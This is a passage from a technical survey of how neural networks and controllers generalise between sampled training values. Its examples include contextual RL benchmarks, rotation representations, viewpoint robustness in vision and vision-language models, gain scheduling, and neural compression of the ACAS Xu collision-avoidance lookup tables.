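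In the original two-route task, that last assumption fails for small ε. A policy can change gradually by choosing between the routes at random, taking the risky one less often as c rises. Let p be the probability that it takes the risky route at c = 0.55. Just below 0.55 the policy loses 0.4(1 − p), and just above it loses 0.6p. The larger of these losses is smallest at p = 0.4, where both equal 0.24. So no policy that varies continuously with c can guarantee a loss below 0.24 across the range, however long it trains. If the risky route's reward is instead 1 − c, a policy can blend the routes in a narrow band around 0.4 and lose almost nothing.

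### The performance continuity hypothesis

In practice, researchers sometimes assume continuity without proving it. Xu, Ma and Li (2022), in *Quantification before Selection*, introduce Active Dynamics Preference, a method that selects which physical settings a simulated robot trains on next. The method divides the range of each parameter, such as friction or torso mass, into bins and keeps scores for each bin. This makes sense only if the policy performs similarly throughout a bin, so they assume that for any policy π there is a constant L such that

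|J(π, c₁) − J(π, c₂)| ≤ L |c₁ − c₂|

They call this the *performance continuity hypothesis* and describe it as natural. It holds with L = 1 for both routes when the reward for the risky one is 1 − c, but it fails in the original two-route task, where a policy that always takes the risky route gets a reward of 1 at c = 0.549 and 0 at c = 0.551. A walking robot's performance might drop just as abruptly if it stays upright at one level of friction and falls over at a slightly lower one.

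Even where the hypothesis holds, it covers only a single fixed policy. Xu and colleagues use a parameter-blind policy, but a parameter-conditioned one can follow a different rule at each value of c. If π₁ is its rule at c₁ and π₂ its rule at c₂, the change in its return is

J(π₁, c₁) − J(π₂, c₂) = [ J(π₁, c₁) − J(π₁, c₂) ] + [ J(π₁, c₂) − J(π₂, c₂) ]

The hypothesis limits the first bracket but not the second, which compares two different rules in the same environment. In the task where the risky route pays 1 − c, the return of the policy that switches at c = 0.25 drops from 0.75 to 0.6 at the switch, although the return from each route varies smoothly. Xu and colleagues recognise the problem and write that there is no evidence that a parameter-conditioned policy will generalise to unseen parameters just because its input is changed.

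The hypothesis supports a cruder approach. A developer could train a separate policy at each grid value and, at any other value, use the policy from the nearest one. Suppose each policy is optimal at its training value and the same L applies to all policies. Moving from the training value to a point at most h away can raise the best achievable return by at most Lh and lower the chosen policy's return by at most Lh, so the policy falls short of the best achievable return by at most 2Lh. A single conditioned network may well do better, but it has no such guarantee, because it doesn't have to follow either neighbour's rule between grid values.

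### The actuator-inversion benchmark

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks in which a parameter changes what an action does. In the simplest tasks, a flag multiplies every action by +1 or −1, so −1 reverses it. Other tasks swap two control channels. Most tasks also vary a continuous quantity, such as mass or arm length.

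They call a set of environments *non-overlapping* if every policy that sees only the current state falls short of the best return by at least some fixed amount in at least one environment. Otherwise, the set is *overlapping*. In practice, they labelled the sets using their own judgement and the performance of blind agents. The overlapping tasks include a point mass with varying mass and friction, a cup that catches a ball on a string, and walking and hopping robots with varying gravity and motor strength. The non-overlapping ones include balancing a pole, running and reaching with inverted controls.

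Benad and colleagues trained each agent on 20 parameter settings, then tested it on those settings, on 20 new ones from the same range, and on 20 from outside that range. They did ten training runs per method. The table gives the combined scores, scaled so that 0 and 1 correspond to fixed reference returns for each task. A *hypernetwork* is a network that produces some of another network's weights.

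| Method | How it handles the parameters | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | ignores them | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Concat | adds the true values to its input | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | feeds the true values to hypernetworks | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Amago | relies on memory of earlier steps | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DMA | infers them from recent steps and adds them to its input | 0.71 | 0.72 |
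| DMA-Pearl | as DMA, but favours smoothly varying estimates | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DMA* | as DMA, with masking and normalisation | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| DMA*-SH | as DMA*, but feeds its estimate to one shared hypernetwork | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The clearest result is the drop in domain randomisation's score from 0.71 to 0.41. A policy that can't detect which way the motors are wired has to compromise between opposite commands. The other methods perform fairly well, including Concat, which simply adds the parameters to the input. Benad and colleagues describe DMA-Pearl as uncompetitive on non-overlapping tasks because it favours smooth estimates, but its score of 0.73 is close to those of Concat and Amago.

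These scores are weak evidence about gaps between training values because they combine trained, interpolated and extrapolated settings. DMA*-SH's reported 11.5% advantage over Concat comes from settings outside the trained range. Agents also trained on both values of the flag, and only the mass or length takes new values in testing. The inversion tasks therefore test whether an agent can learn two incompatible behaviours and choose between them.

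In one task, the right action changes direction within a continuous training range. The agent must keep a number x near zero, and its action a changes x at the rate c₁a + c₂a². Both coefficients lie between −5 and 5 in training. When x is positive, the agent generally needs a negative action if c₁ is above zero and a positive action if c₁ is below zero. If the 20 training settings are drawn uniformly at random, the gap between the nearest values of c₁ on either side of zero averages about 0.95. Fewer than one in ten interpolated test settings would fall in that gap, so an agent that changed direction at the wrong value of c₁ within it could still have a good average score.

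Benad and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer hypernetworks. With inverted motors, the right action is roughly c × s, where s is the action that would be right with normal wiring. They prove that a ReLU network with c and s as inputs can't compute this product exactly over a continuous range of both, because such a network is piecewise linear. A hypernetwork can, since it can turn c into a weight that multiplies s.

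That limit doesn't apply if c is always +1 or −1. For s between −1 and 1, the function |s + c| − 1 equals s when c = 1 and −s when c = −1, and a network needs only two ReLU units to compute it. But if c were later allowed to vary continuously and set to 0, the function would output −1 at s = 0, a full-strength command in a state where the correct output is 0 at both training settings.

### Jumps that come from the output format

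Sometimes the right answer varies smoothly but the system's representation of it jumps. Suppose a network takes an image of an object on a turntable and outputs the object's angle as a number from 0 to 360. The correct output is nearly 360 just before a full turn and nearly 0 just after, although the object has barely moved.

If the network trains on views every 10° and joins the samples with straight lines, its output falls from 350° to 0° over the last 10°. At 355° it outputs 175°, which is wrong by 180°, the largest possible error. With views every 1°, the same 180° error occurs at 359.5°. The average error over the whole circle falls from 2.5° to 0.25°, but the worst error doesn't change.

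Xiang and Li (2020), in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, prove that a continuous network that outputs the angle as a single number must be wrong by 180° for at least one view. Over one full turn, the true angle rises by 360° if we keep counting past 360, but the network's output must end where it started because it receives the same view again. The difference between the two therefore changes by 360°, so at some point it must be 180°, or 180° plus a number of full turns. The argument doesn't depend on the training data, so denser sampling can't remove the error. Training the network to output the cosine and sine of the angle can remove it, because the target no longer jumps. A straight line between the samples at 350° and 0° then gives exactly the right direction at 355°.

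Rotations in three dimensions have the same problem. Two common formats are Euler angles, which describe a rotation as three turns in sequence, and quaternions, which use four numbers. According to *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Barnes and colleagues, 2018), every format with four or fewer numbers is discontinuous, but continuous formats exist with five or six.

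Xiang and Li trained networks to convert rotation matrices into several formats. Each network saw 128 million random rotations, and they tested it on another 100 million:

| Output format | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Quaternion | 0.33° | 179.9995° |
| Euler angles | 0.74° | 179.998° |
| Five numbers | 0.08° | 0.43° |
| Six numbers | 0.02° | 0.09° |
| Four quaternions and a selector | 0.02° | 0.11° |

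The quaternion network is sometimes completely wrong, which its mean error does not show. The last row is the paper's own remedy, in which the network produces four candidate quaternions, each unreliable for different rotations, and a classifier picks one. The selected quaternion can jump even though each candidate varies continuously. The paper includes a proof that three candidates are not enough.

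A continuous format doesn't help if the object is symmetrical. Xiang and Li also trained networks to estimate the rotation of a cloud of points. When the cloud had no symmetry, the largest error with the six-number format was 3.7°. They then used a cloud that looks the same after a half turn about any of three axes, and counted any rotation that reproduced the cloud as correct. Every input then had several correct answers, but no continuous network can choose among them consistently across all rotations. The largest error rose to 115.6°, and using four candidates with a selector reduced it to 3.1°.

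## Object recognition between trained views, lighting and positions

In object recognition, the right answer usually doesn't change with the environment parameter. A chair is still a chair when the camera moves, the light changes or it appears elsewhere in the picture. For any one object, the correct function is therefore constant, so L_f is zero and the earlier bound on the error between samples reduces to ε + L_g h. Any new error between two trained views arises because the network's output changed when it should have stayed the same.

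Recognising objects from views between the trained ones can still be hard, because the network receives only the pixels and not the viewing angle, and the pixels can change a great deal when the camera moves a little. Some views are also ambiguous for anyone. A mug and a bowl can look much alike from directly below, so perfect accuracy isn't always a fair reference.

### A fixed set of cameras

*RotationNet* (Kanezaki, Matsushita and Nishida, 2016) describes a network that recognises an object from one or more photographs, each taken from a fixed camera position. In one arrangement, 12 cameras stand 30° apart in a circle around an upright object. In another, 20 cameras surround the object at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, a solid with 12 five-sided faces. For each photograph, the network produces a set of category scores for every camera position, then selects the category and positions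 that fit together best. It cannot represent a position between cameras. Such a position can be up to 15° from the nearest camera on the circle, and up to about 37° on the dodecahedron, at the centre of a face.

Kanezaki and colleagues tested how much this matters using 3D models of objects in 55 categories from ShapeNet, a large library of such models. When the models are aligned, all the chairs face the same way, so each camera always photographs the same side of a chair. They compared aligned models with randomly rotated ones:

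| Training models | Test models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 90% |
| aligned | randomly rotated | 38% |
| randomly rotated | randomly rotated | 73% |

The scores of 90% and 38% come from training on the same aligned models, so the drop of 52 points is due to the orientation of the test models. Even after training on rotated models, the network got only 73% of the rotated test models right, which suggests that they are harder to recognise and that the drop overstates the between-sample gap. If 90% is the reference for aligned models and 73% for rotated ones, the gap accounts for 35 points of the drop and the harder task for the other 17.

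Even the 35 points may not come entirely from failed interpolation. Kanezaki and colleagues don't specify which camera arrangement they used for this test. With the circle of cameras, a random rotation would often show the underside of an object, which is outside the trained range. With the dodecahedron, the cameras surround the object, but a rotation can still turn the picture on its side. The 38% is an average over small and large departures from the trained views, so it can't show how accuracy falls with distance from the nearest trained view.

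Training on rotated models probably helped because it filled in the views between cameras. Each chair still appeared from a fixed set of positions, but the chairs were rotated differently, so together they covered many more angles. Kanezaki and colleagues also improved the original network's accuracy without retraining it, by rotating each test model several times and keeping the highest scores. Presumably one of the rotations often brought the object close to a trained view. This method needs a 3D model of the object or a camera that can move around it.

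The position of the cameras matters as well as their spacing. Kanezaki and colleagues rotated the dodecahedron of cameras to 11 orientations and trained and tested a network at each. On ModelNet40, a set of 3D models in 40 categories, the smallest network's accuracy ranged from 92.8% to 96.4% across orientations. The average over all 11 orientations differed by only about one point between architectures. The same orientation was best for all three architectures, and it was also the best on a separate validation set.

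This resembles the sine wave result, where sliding the grid along the wave changed the error without changing the fill distance. But these networks were trained and tested at the same camera positions, so the result shows that some sets of views are more informative than others, not which set leaves the smallest errors at positions between the trained views.

### Accuracy at every orientation

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, mapped where recognition succeeds and fails. They trained networks to tell apart 50 objects, such as 50 aeroplanes, so chance accuracy was 2%. In training, between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared at all orientations, and the rest only in a narrow range.

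Three angles define an orientation. In one experiment, the restricted objects could take any value of one angle, but another stayed within about 6° of zero and the third within about 14°. If the three angles are the axes of a cube, this range fills about 0.5% of it. Cooper and colleagues divided the cube into small cells, which they call "cubelets", and measured accuracy on the restricted objects in each cell.

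Accuracy reached 100% on new images within the trained range. Outside it, accuracy was highest right next to the trained range. The maps also show a band of fairly high accuracy in the shape of a figure eight, with two dark holes where the network mostly fails. The band consists mainly of *in-plane rotations*, which turn the picture like a photograph on a table. Average accuracy was always well above chance for the orientations that Cooper and colleagues class as generalisable, but it was at or below chance for the others.

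To describe the pattern, they compare each new orientation with the trained ones. Any two orientations differ by a single rotation through some angle φ (from 0 to π) about some axis e. If c is the direction of the camera's line of sight, two of their measures are

A = max (1 − φ/π) and E = max |c · e|

where each maximum is over all trained orientations. A is high when a small rotation is enough, and E is high when the rotation is in-plane. Suppose an aeroplane appeared at only one orientation in training. Turning the picture by 90° gives A = 0.5 and E = 1, while turning the aeroplane by 30° about an axis at right angles to the line of sight gives A = 0.83 and E = 0.

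E predicted accuracy better than A for aeroplanes and cars, but A was better for irregular figures made of blocks. Another measure covers matching silhouettes, since a network trained on an aeroplane's front view could also recognise it from behind. A formula combining these measures had a correlation above 0.8 with measured accuracy in every experiment. However, Cooper and colleagues tuned the formula's 12 adjustable numbers to maximise that correlation, so it shows that the rules describe the existing maps well, which is easier than predicting a new one.

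In-plane rotations are easier partly because the same surfaces stay visible and keep the same shapes relative to one another. A turn in depth hides some parts and reveals others. Cooper and colleagues suggest this may be why the networks fail on turns in depth, though they call it speculation.

The networks still had to learn to recognise a part, such as a wing, when it points a different way, and they seem to have learned this from the objects that appeared at all orientations. Including more of these objects, with the total number of images unchanged, raised accuracy on the restricted objects, mostly at in-plane rotations. Units near the network's output also tended to respond consistently across the same orientations for both groups of objects. The pattern appeared in four architectures, and pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changed it little.

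Most of the tested orientations were outside the restricted objects' trained range, so these maps are not a direct test of interpolation. They are closer to a test of the new combinations that Kirk and colleagues describe, because training included every object and every orientation, but not every pairing. They do show that the angle between two views is a poor measure of how different the views are to a network. Developers can cover in-plane rotations by rotating the existing training pictures without taking new ones, and Cooper and colleagues found that this produced high accuracy throughout the band. Rotations in depth require new views of the object, so extra cameras are most useful there.

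### Failures inside a continuously sampled range

One way to address gaps between fixed camera positions is to draw a new position at random for every image. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, using about half a million computer-generated images of ShapeNet objects in 11 categories. Ten numbers set the camera's position, aim, tilt and field of view, and 11 more described each of up to four lights. They drew these numbers from fixed, continuous distributions, mostly uniform, and used the same distributions for training and testing.

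They then searched for failures near images that a network had classified correctly. Their method, CMA-Search, works as follows:

1. It starts from the camera settings of a correctly classified image.
2. It draws a group of nearby settings from a bell-shaped distribution, renders an image at each and runs the network on it.
3. If the network misclassifies any of these images, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, it shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings where the network was least confident in the right category, then draws again, for up to 15 rounds.

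The search stays inside the training range and can vary the lighting instead of the camera. The table gives each network's accuracy on new images of the training objects, followed by the share of searches that found a failure. The camera change is the average distance to the failure, as a percentage of the parameters' range. ViT and the two versions of DeiT are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them together. The other networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image.

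| Network | Accuracy | Camera failures | Camera change | Lighting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.8% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.8% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.3% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.2% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.3% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.3% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.2% | 55% |

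For 71% of the images that ResNet18 classified correctly, the search found a misclassified neighbour, usually after a very small camera movement. Continuous sampling alone doesn't make a network reliable at every value in the range.

Each search tries many images and stops at the first mistake, so the failure rates don't measure the probability that a random small movement will cause an error. These networks also misclassify between 18% and 42% of ordinary test images, so it isn't surprising that a search finds a mistake nearby.

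High average accuracy doesn't remove the problem either. Madan and colleagues also trained networks on a much simpler task, telling which of two separate boxes a point came from. The networks were more than 99% accurate on random test points, but unless the training set was extremely large, the search found a misclassified point near almost every correctly classified one. Robustness required almost 100 times as many training points in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions ten million points were not enough.

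The number of dimensions also helps to explain the results for images. Any value in a continuous range can be drawn, but training still uses a finite set. Each 3D object had 1,000 images, fewer than the 1,024 needed for an even grid with just two values of each of the ten camera parameters, before any variation in lighting. Images of other objects in the same category help to fill the gaps, but the sampling is much sparser than one might expect from half a million images.

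In the two-box task, the failures formed a connected region beside the boundary between the classes. Madan and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had put the boundary slightly in the wrong place, like the misplaced switch between routes in the previous section. Isolated spikes throughout the range would have suggested that the function was too rough. They argue that the same explanation holds for images, but they couldn't draw the boundary between two object categories to check. In the 100-dimensional task, adding 20,000 of the failures to 100,000 training points did not lower the failure rate. Changing the starting weights could make a large difference. With 20 dimensions and 100,000 points, one network had a failure rate of 14%, but retraining on the same data from different starting weights gave an average failure rate of 99%.

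Madan and colleagues found no camera positions or lighting conditions where errors were clearly concentrated. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, however, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) plotted the error of a ResNet-50 as the camera moved around an object and found several distinct regions of high error. Viewpoints that were bad for one object were often bad for others in its class. Differences in the training data may explain the disagreement. Madan and colleagues sampled viewpoints evenly, whereas people usually photograph objects from a few familiar angles, so a network trained on ordinary photographs has large gaps at unfamiliar angles. If so, sampling viewpoints evenly removes the large regions of high error but leaves small failures scattered across the range.

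### Small shifts and the pixel grid

An object's position in the picture is also a continuous parameter, and a network can be sensitive to it even if the training images cover every position. One reason is aliasing inside the network. Many convolutional networks repeatedly reduce the resolution of their internal image by keeping only every second value in each direction. Take a row of pixels with the values

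0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1

Keeping every second value of the striped pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, starting with the first, gives 0, 0, 0, 0, which is solid black. If the picture moves by one pixel, the same step gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is solid white. By the sampling theorem, samples two pixels apart are too sparse to capture a pattern that repeats every two pixels.

A network that halves the resolution five times treats shifts by multiples of 32 pixels consistently, apart from effects at the picture's edges, because its internal values move by a whole number of steps. Other shifts have no such guarantee. The 32-pixel grid comes from the network's architecture, so training on more positions can teach the network to compensate but doesn't remove the cause.

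*Anti-aliased networks* blur the values slightly before discarding half of them. If each value in the example becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the whole row becomes 0.5, so a shift of one pixel makes no difference, but the stripes also disappear. *Truly shift-invariant networks* instead keep whichever half has the larger overall size. In the example, they would keep the 1s both before and after the shift.

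In the tests by Madan and colleagues, anti-aliasing raised ResNet18's accuracy from 75% to 82% on the training objects and from 70% to 74% on new ones. It also reduced the share of successful camera searches from 71% to 45%. For lighting searches, the share fell only from 42% to 40%, which could easily be chance with about 200 searches per network. Anti-aliasing probably helps more with the camera because a change in aim shifts the object across the picture. It doesn't solve the problem of changes in perspective, since 45% of camera searches still succeeded. Camera searches also combine shifts with other movements, so these results don't measure how much anti-aliasing helps with pure pixel shifts.

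### Current vision and vision-language models

Developers now often use large models trained on huge image collections, including vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Nobody chose a grid of training viewpoints for these collections, and outsiders usually can't tell which views they contain, so it is hard to tell whether a test view was among the trained ones. Most recent tests instead check whether a model stays correct or consistent when the picture changes.

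Small shifts in a picture's position can still change a model's answer. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested several models on eight versions of each picture, shifted sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, with the strip that fell off one edge wrapped round to the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer on at least one version for 19% of pictures, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for 17%. Five smaller open models ranged from 11% to 24%.

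Only 8% of GPT-4o's individual answers changed. If those changes had been spread independently over the pictures, about half of the pictures would have had at least one, so the instability is concentrated in a minority. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were more likely to be right on pictures where their answers stayed the same. Some of the changes may be unrelated to the shift, because a hosted model can give different answers to identical requests.

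*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Shifting the pictures changed 6.2% of the model's answers and affected 16.8% of the pictures. Of the changed answers, 694 went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, so comparing average accuracy before and after the shift would have missed most of the changes. In the three model families tested, larger models were more accurate but at least as sensitive to changes in the picture.

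Aliasing may contribute to the changed answers. Wani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that cutting an image into patches introduces aliasing, and a shift of a few pixels changes the content of every patch. But the changed answers alone can't show whether the problem is in the image processing or in the language model that uses its output.

Results for new viewpoints are more mixed. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) measured how well image models mark out objects at viewpoints away from a set of reference views. Three generations of the DINO model and OpenAI's CLIP held up best overall, while SigLIP2 and TIPS got much worse at extreme viewpoints. Results for stoves were almost the same from every viewpoint, but the models had more trouble with an object that had a very thin structure. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well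 vision-language models judge how far a task has progressed by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most did considerably worse when the two came from different viewpoints, with especially large drops for small and medium-sized models.

Some abilities have improved quickly. *VISTA* (2026) tested whether models could identify the front and top directions of ten household appliances and their parts from pictures. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o identified the front correctly in 38 of 68 cases, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, did so in 63. However, the pictures showed each object from six directions along its own axes. These are the most familiar views, so the improvement may not extend to the angles between them.

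RotationNet's drop from 90% to 38% is therefore a poor estimate for a model trained on varied photographs, and GPT-4o's 19% may be too high for its successors. But the combination of good average accuracy and scattered failures after small changes does seem to last. It appears both in the networks that Madan and colleagues trained and in newer vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL-2B.

The generalisation gap between trained views is easier to measure directly when developers choose the views themselves, as they often do in robotics. For example, *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes robot policies trained with cameras every 15° and tested at the remaining positions on a 5° grid.

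## Controllers fitted to a table of grid points: aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers interpolated controllers between sampled conditions long before they used neural networks. An aircraft responds differently to its controls at different speeds and altitudes, so a single feedback rule rarely suits the whole range. In *gain scheduling*, engineers pick a set of operating points, such as combinations of speed and altitude, and design a simple controller for each, with gains that set how strongly it reacts to each error. In flight, the system measures the current speed and altitude and interpolates the gains between the nearest operating points.

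Two controllers can each be stable while their average is not. Suppose a system has two errors, x₁ and x₂, which should both shrink to zero, and suppose the physics hardly differs between two neighbouring operating points, so that averaging the gains averages the rates of change:

| Controller | Rate of change of x₁ | Rate of change of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | −x₁ + 10x₂ | −x₂ |
| B | −x₁ | 10x₁ − x₂ |
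| Average of A and B | −x₁ + 5x₂ | 5x₁ − x₂ |

Under A, x₂ decays on its own and x₁ then follows, while under B the order is reversed. Under the average, each error feeds the other, and if both start at 1 they grow about 55-fold in one unit of time. Switching rapidly between A and B has nearly the same effect as averaging them, so a stable controller at every value doesn't guarantee stability if the value can change quickly.

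Guarantees for gain scheduling therefore need extra conditions. One is that the controller is stable between the operating points as well as at them, and that the value changes slowly compared with the time the system takes to settle. Another is that a single energy-like quantity, a Lyapunov function, decreases over time at every operating point. If this function has the quadratic form V = xᵀPx, its rate of change under a blend of two controlled systems is the weighted average of its rates under each, so it also decreases under the blend, even if the value changes quickly. (No such V exists for A and B.) This argument assumes that the system between two operating points is a blend of the systems at those points, which is only roughly true of an aircraft. Where it is not, engineers have to check more points and limit how much the system can change between them, much as the fill-distance bound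 does.

### How ACAS Xu chooses an advisory

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, has a much larger grid. Once a second it gives the aircraft carrying it (the *ownship*) one of five advisories about another aircraft (the *intruder*). The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre required), weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5° a second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3° a second).

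The advisory depends on seven quantities. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the number of grid values for each:

| Quantity | Grid values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 41 |
| Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | 39 |
| Intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's | 39 |
| Ownship's speed | 12 |
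| Intruder's speed | 12 |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | 10 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |

The first six variables give 89,799,840 grid points, and each previous advisory has its own table of that size. The table covers only some values of distance and angle, so the same problem arises between the points, even though distance and angle change during an encounter and so are not strictly environment parameters.

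The system works in three steps:

1. Before any flight, an optimisation method called dynamic programming works out the expected cost of each advisory at every grid point, and the table stores these costs.
2. In flight, the system estimates the seven quantities and rounds them to the nearest grid point.
3. It looks up the costs stored there and issues the advisory with the lowest.

Each of the five tables takes up 944 megabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, worked with a version that took up over two gigabytes in total, while older avionics hardware had about 120 megabytes available. They trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. The network took up 2.4 megabytes, but was 50 times slower than the table at producing an advisory. They then split the job among 45 small networks, one for each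 combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. These were slightly faster than the table.

Each small network receives the other five quantities as continuous inputs, so it interpolates over distance, angles and speeds, but not over the time until loss of vertical separation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists the nine values of this time as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. At 34 seconds, the system has to use a network trained for another value, such as 20 or 50.

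### Fitting the table

A small error in the scores can change the advisory, because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores. When Julian and colleagues trained the single large network to minimise the ordinary squared error, it reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Penalising errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse or another look better raised this to 90–94%. Across all table points, including those where no manoeuvre is needed, this second network's advisory differed from the table's at 2%.

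The table also contained a jump. If the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they kept flying straight, the table penalised "clear of conflict" so that the system didn't end the alert too early. In one example, that advisory's score was around zero on one side of the boundary and −15 or lower on the other. The small networks fitted this jump badly, and training them to fit it also made them less accurate elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the networks' output, using a formula for how close the aircraft will come. The formula uses the exact state, so it puts the jump in the intended place between grid points as well as at them.

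They compared the systems in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft come dangerously close, and a reversal means the system changes the direction of its turn.

| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| With the penalty handled separately | 1.56 | 4.4% |
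| With the table's later cost adjustments also used in training | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The final networks did about as well as the table at avoiding collisions. Julian and colleagues say a network can outperform the table because it is continuous and so interpolates between grid points better than rounding does. They show one encounter where the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and another where it turned the other way, and the network avoided a near collision in both. But the final difference in collisions is only 1.4%, which could easily be chance. The single large network had a clearer advantage in an earlier test, with 18% fewer near collisions than the table. Neither simulation separates the effect of better interpolation from that of errors at the table points, some of which may be harmless or even helpful.

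### What counts as correct between table points

Suppose that, with everything else fixed, the table has the following invented costs at two neighbouring distances:

| Distance | Cost of "clear of conflict" | Cost of a weak left turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 feet | 8 | 5 |
| 12,000 feet | 1 | 3 |

At 10,000 feet the best advisory is to turn, and at 12,000 feet it is to fly on. If the system rounds to the nearest grid point, it switches advisories at 11,000 feet. If it interpolated the costs linearly, it would switch at 11,200. The two methods therefore give different advisories at 11,100 feet, although both match the table exactly at the grid points. A network that fits both entries could switch anywhere between 10,000 and 12,000 feet.

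Sources disagree about which method the original system uses. Julian and colleagues describe rounding to the nearest point, as do Boniol and colleagues, whereas Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, write that the original implementations interpolate the scores. The two methods are less distinct in flight because sensors are imperfect. ACAS Xu considers several possible states, weights their scores by how likely each state is and adds them up for each advisory. If the states round to different grid points, the system in effect averages neighbouring entries.

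The full output of the dynamic programming would have been a better reference for the values in between. It was 180 times larger than the table Julian and colleagues used, because the developers had removed states in areas where the scores varied smoothly. The removed entries lie between the remaining ones, and their correct scores were known. Comparing both the rounded table and the networks with these entries would have measured the between-sample gap directly, at least in the smooth areas. The published comparison relied on simulated encounters instead.

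Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, propose modelling both aircraft and the controller together and proving that no possible starting position leads to a collision. They point out that training examples specify a network's behaviour only at individual points, so there is no complete specification to check it against. Their approach avoids the question of which advisory is correct, so a network could disagree with the table anywhere as long as the aircraft stay apart.

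### Disagreement at the table points

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the table, taking the first network for each previous advisory. The networks agreed with the table at 92–99% of points where its advisory was "clear of conflict", but at only 57–70% of points where it required a turn.

These errors occur at table points, and the comparison included no states in between, so they are not evidence of a between-sample gap, though the paper presents them as a weakness of approximating the table with neural networks. "Clear of conflict" covers large, uniform regions, which are easy to fit. The turn advisories occupy narrower regions with more boundaries, where a slight error in the scores can change the advisory. The agreement rate counts a weak left turn in place of a strong left turn the same as a turn in the wrong direction, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the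 disagreements are.

The networks were also probably trained on a different table. Julian and colleagues describe a table with 120 million points across all previous advisories, while the five tables that Boniol and colleagues used have about 449 million. The networks cover nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, but the newer tables have ten. Julian and colleagues also changed the scores several times before training. Low agreement could therefore mean that the networks fit their own table badly, or that the developers changed the advisories between the two versions. If the older grid was coarser, some points in the newer tables lie between the networks' training points, so the result may include some interpolation error after all.

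Outsiders can't easily settle this. For *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) asked for the original training data, but the networks' developers could not release it for regulatory reasons. Jia and Rinard instead generated a table with HorizontalCAS, an open-source system inspired by ACAS Xu, which they extended to cover several speeds. Their two networks matched the table's advisory at 96.9% and 98.5% of points. The paper doesn't report the turn advisories separately, so these averages could hide a weakness there, as the 98% overall agreement did for Julian and colleagues' large network.

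Boniol and colleagues' own solution avoids approximation by storing the table as *binary decision diagrams*, networks of yes-or-no questions that merge identical branches. The diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes for each previous advisory and reproduce the table's choice at every grid point. They don't store the costs, so they can't combine costs from several intruders, and off the grid they depend on the same rounding as the table.

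### Safety nets

A *safety net* keeps the neural network but adds a small table of advisories for states where the network is wrong or has not been proven correct. The system checks this table first and uses the network only if the table doesn't cover the current state.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the method divided the space of possible encounters into boxes with edges at the table's grid values. Verification programs then tried to prove, for each box, that the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout. They started with a fast method that calculates a guaranteed but loose range for the network's outputs, then used slower, more exact methods on the undecided boxes. Any box still without a proof went into the safety net.

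This took 304,000 boxes with no time left until loss of vertical separation and with the two speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second. Each speed has 12 grid values, and so 11 intervals between neighbouring values. That gives 121 combinations of intervals, so covering every speed would take about 37 million boxes. Each box would also have five dimensions instead of three, which makes the proofs harder. The safety nets for the two best designs took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes, but the networks took up 122 and 218 megabytes.

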